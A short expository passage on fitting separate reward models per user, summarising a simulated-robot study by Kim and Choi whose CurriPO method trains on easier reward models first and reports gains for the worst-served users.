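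A third approach is to record who gave each label and fit a separate reward model for each person or group. Kim and Choi do this for simulated robots whose users want different speeds and styles of movement. They find that even when every user's reward model is accurate, some are much harder to train against than others, which creates a new group of badly served users. Their method, CurriPO, starts with the reward models that are easier to train against and uses the resulting behaviour as the starting point for the harder ones. Each user then gets the saved version that their own reward model scores highest. Average satisfaction was 1.2 to 2.1 times that of the best alternative, and the users who had been worst served gained the most.

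The users in these experiments were computer scripts with known preferences, and the robots could behave differently for each one. If a chatbot gives everyone the same answer, though, its developer must still decide how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.
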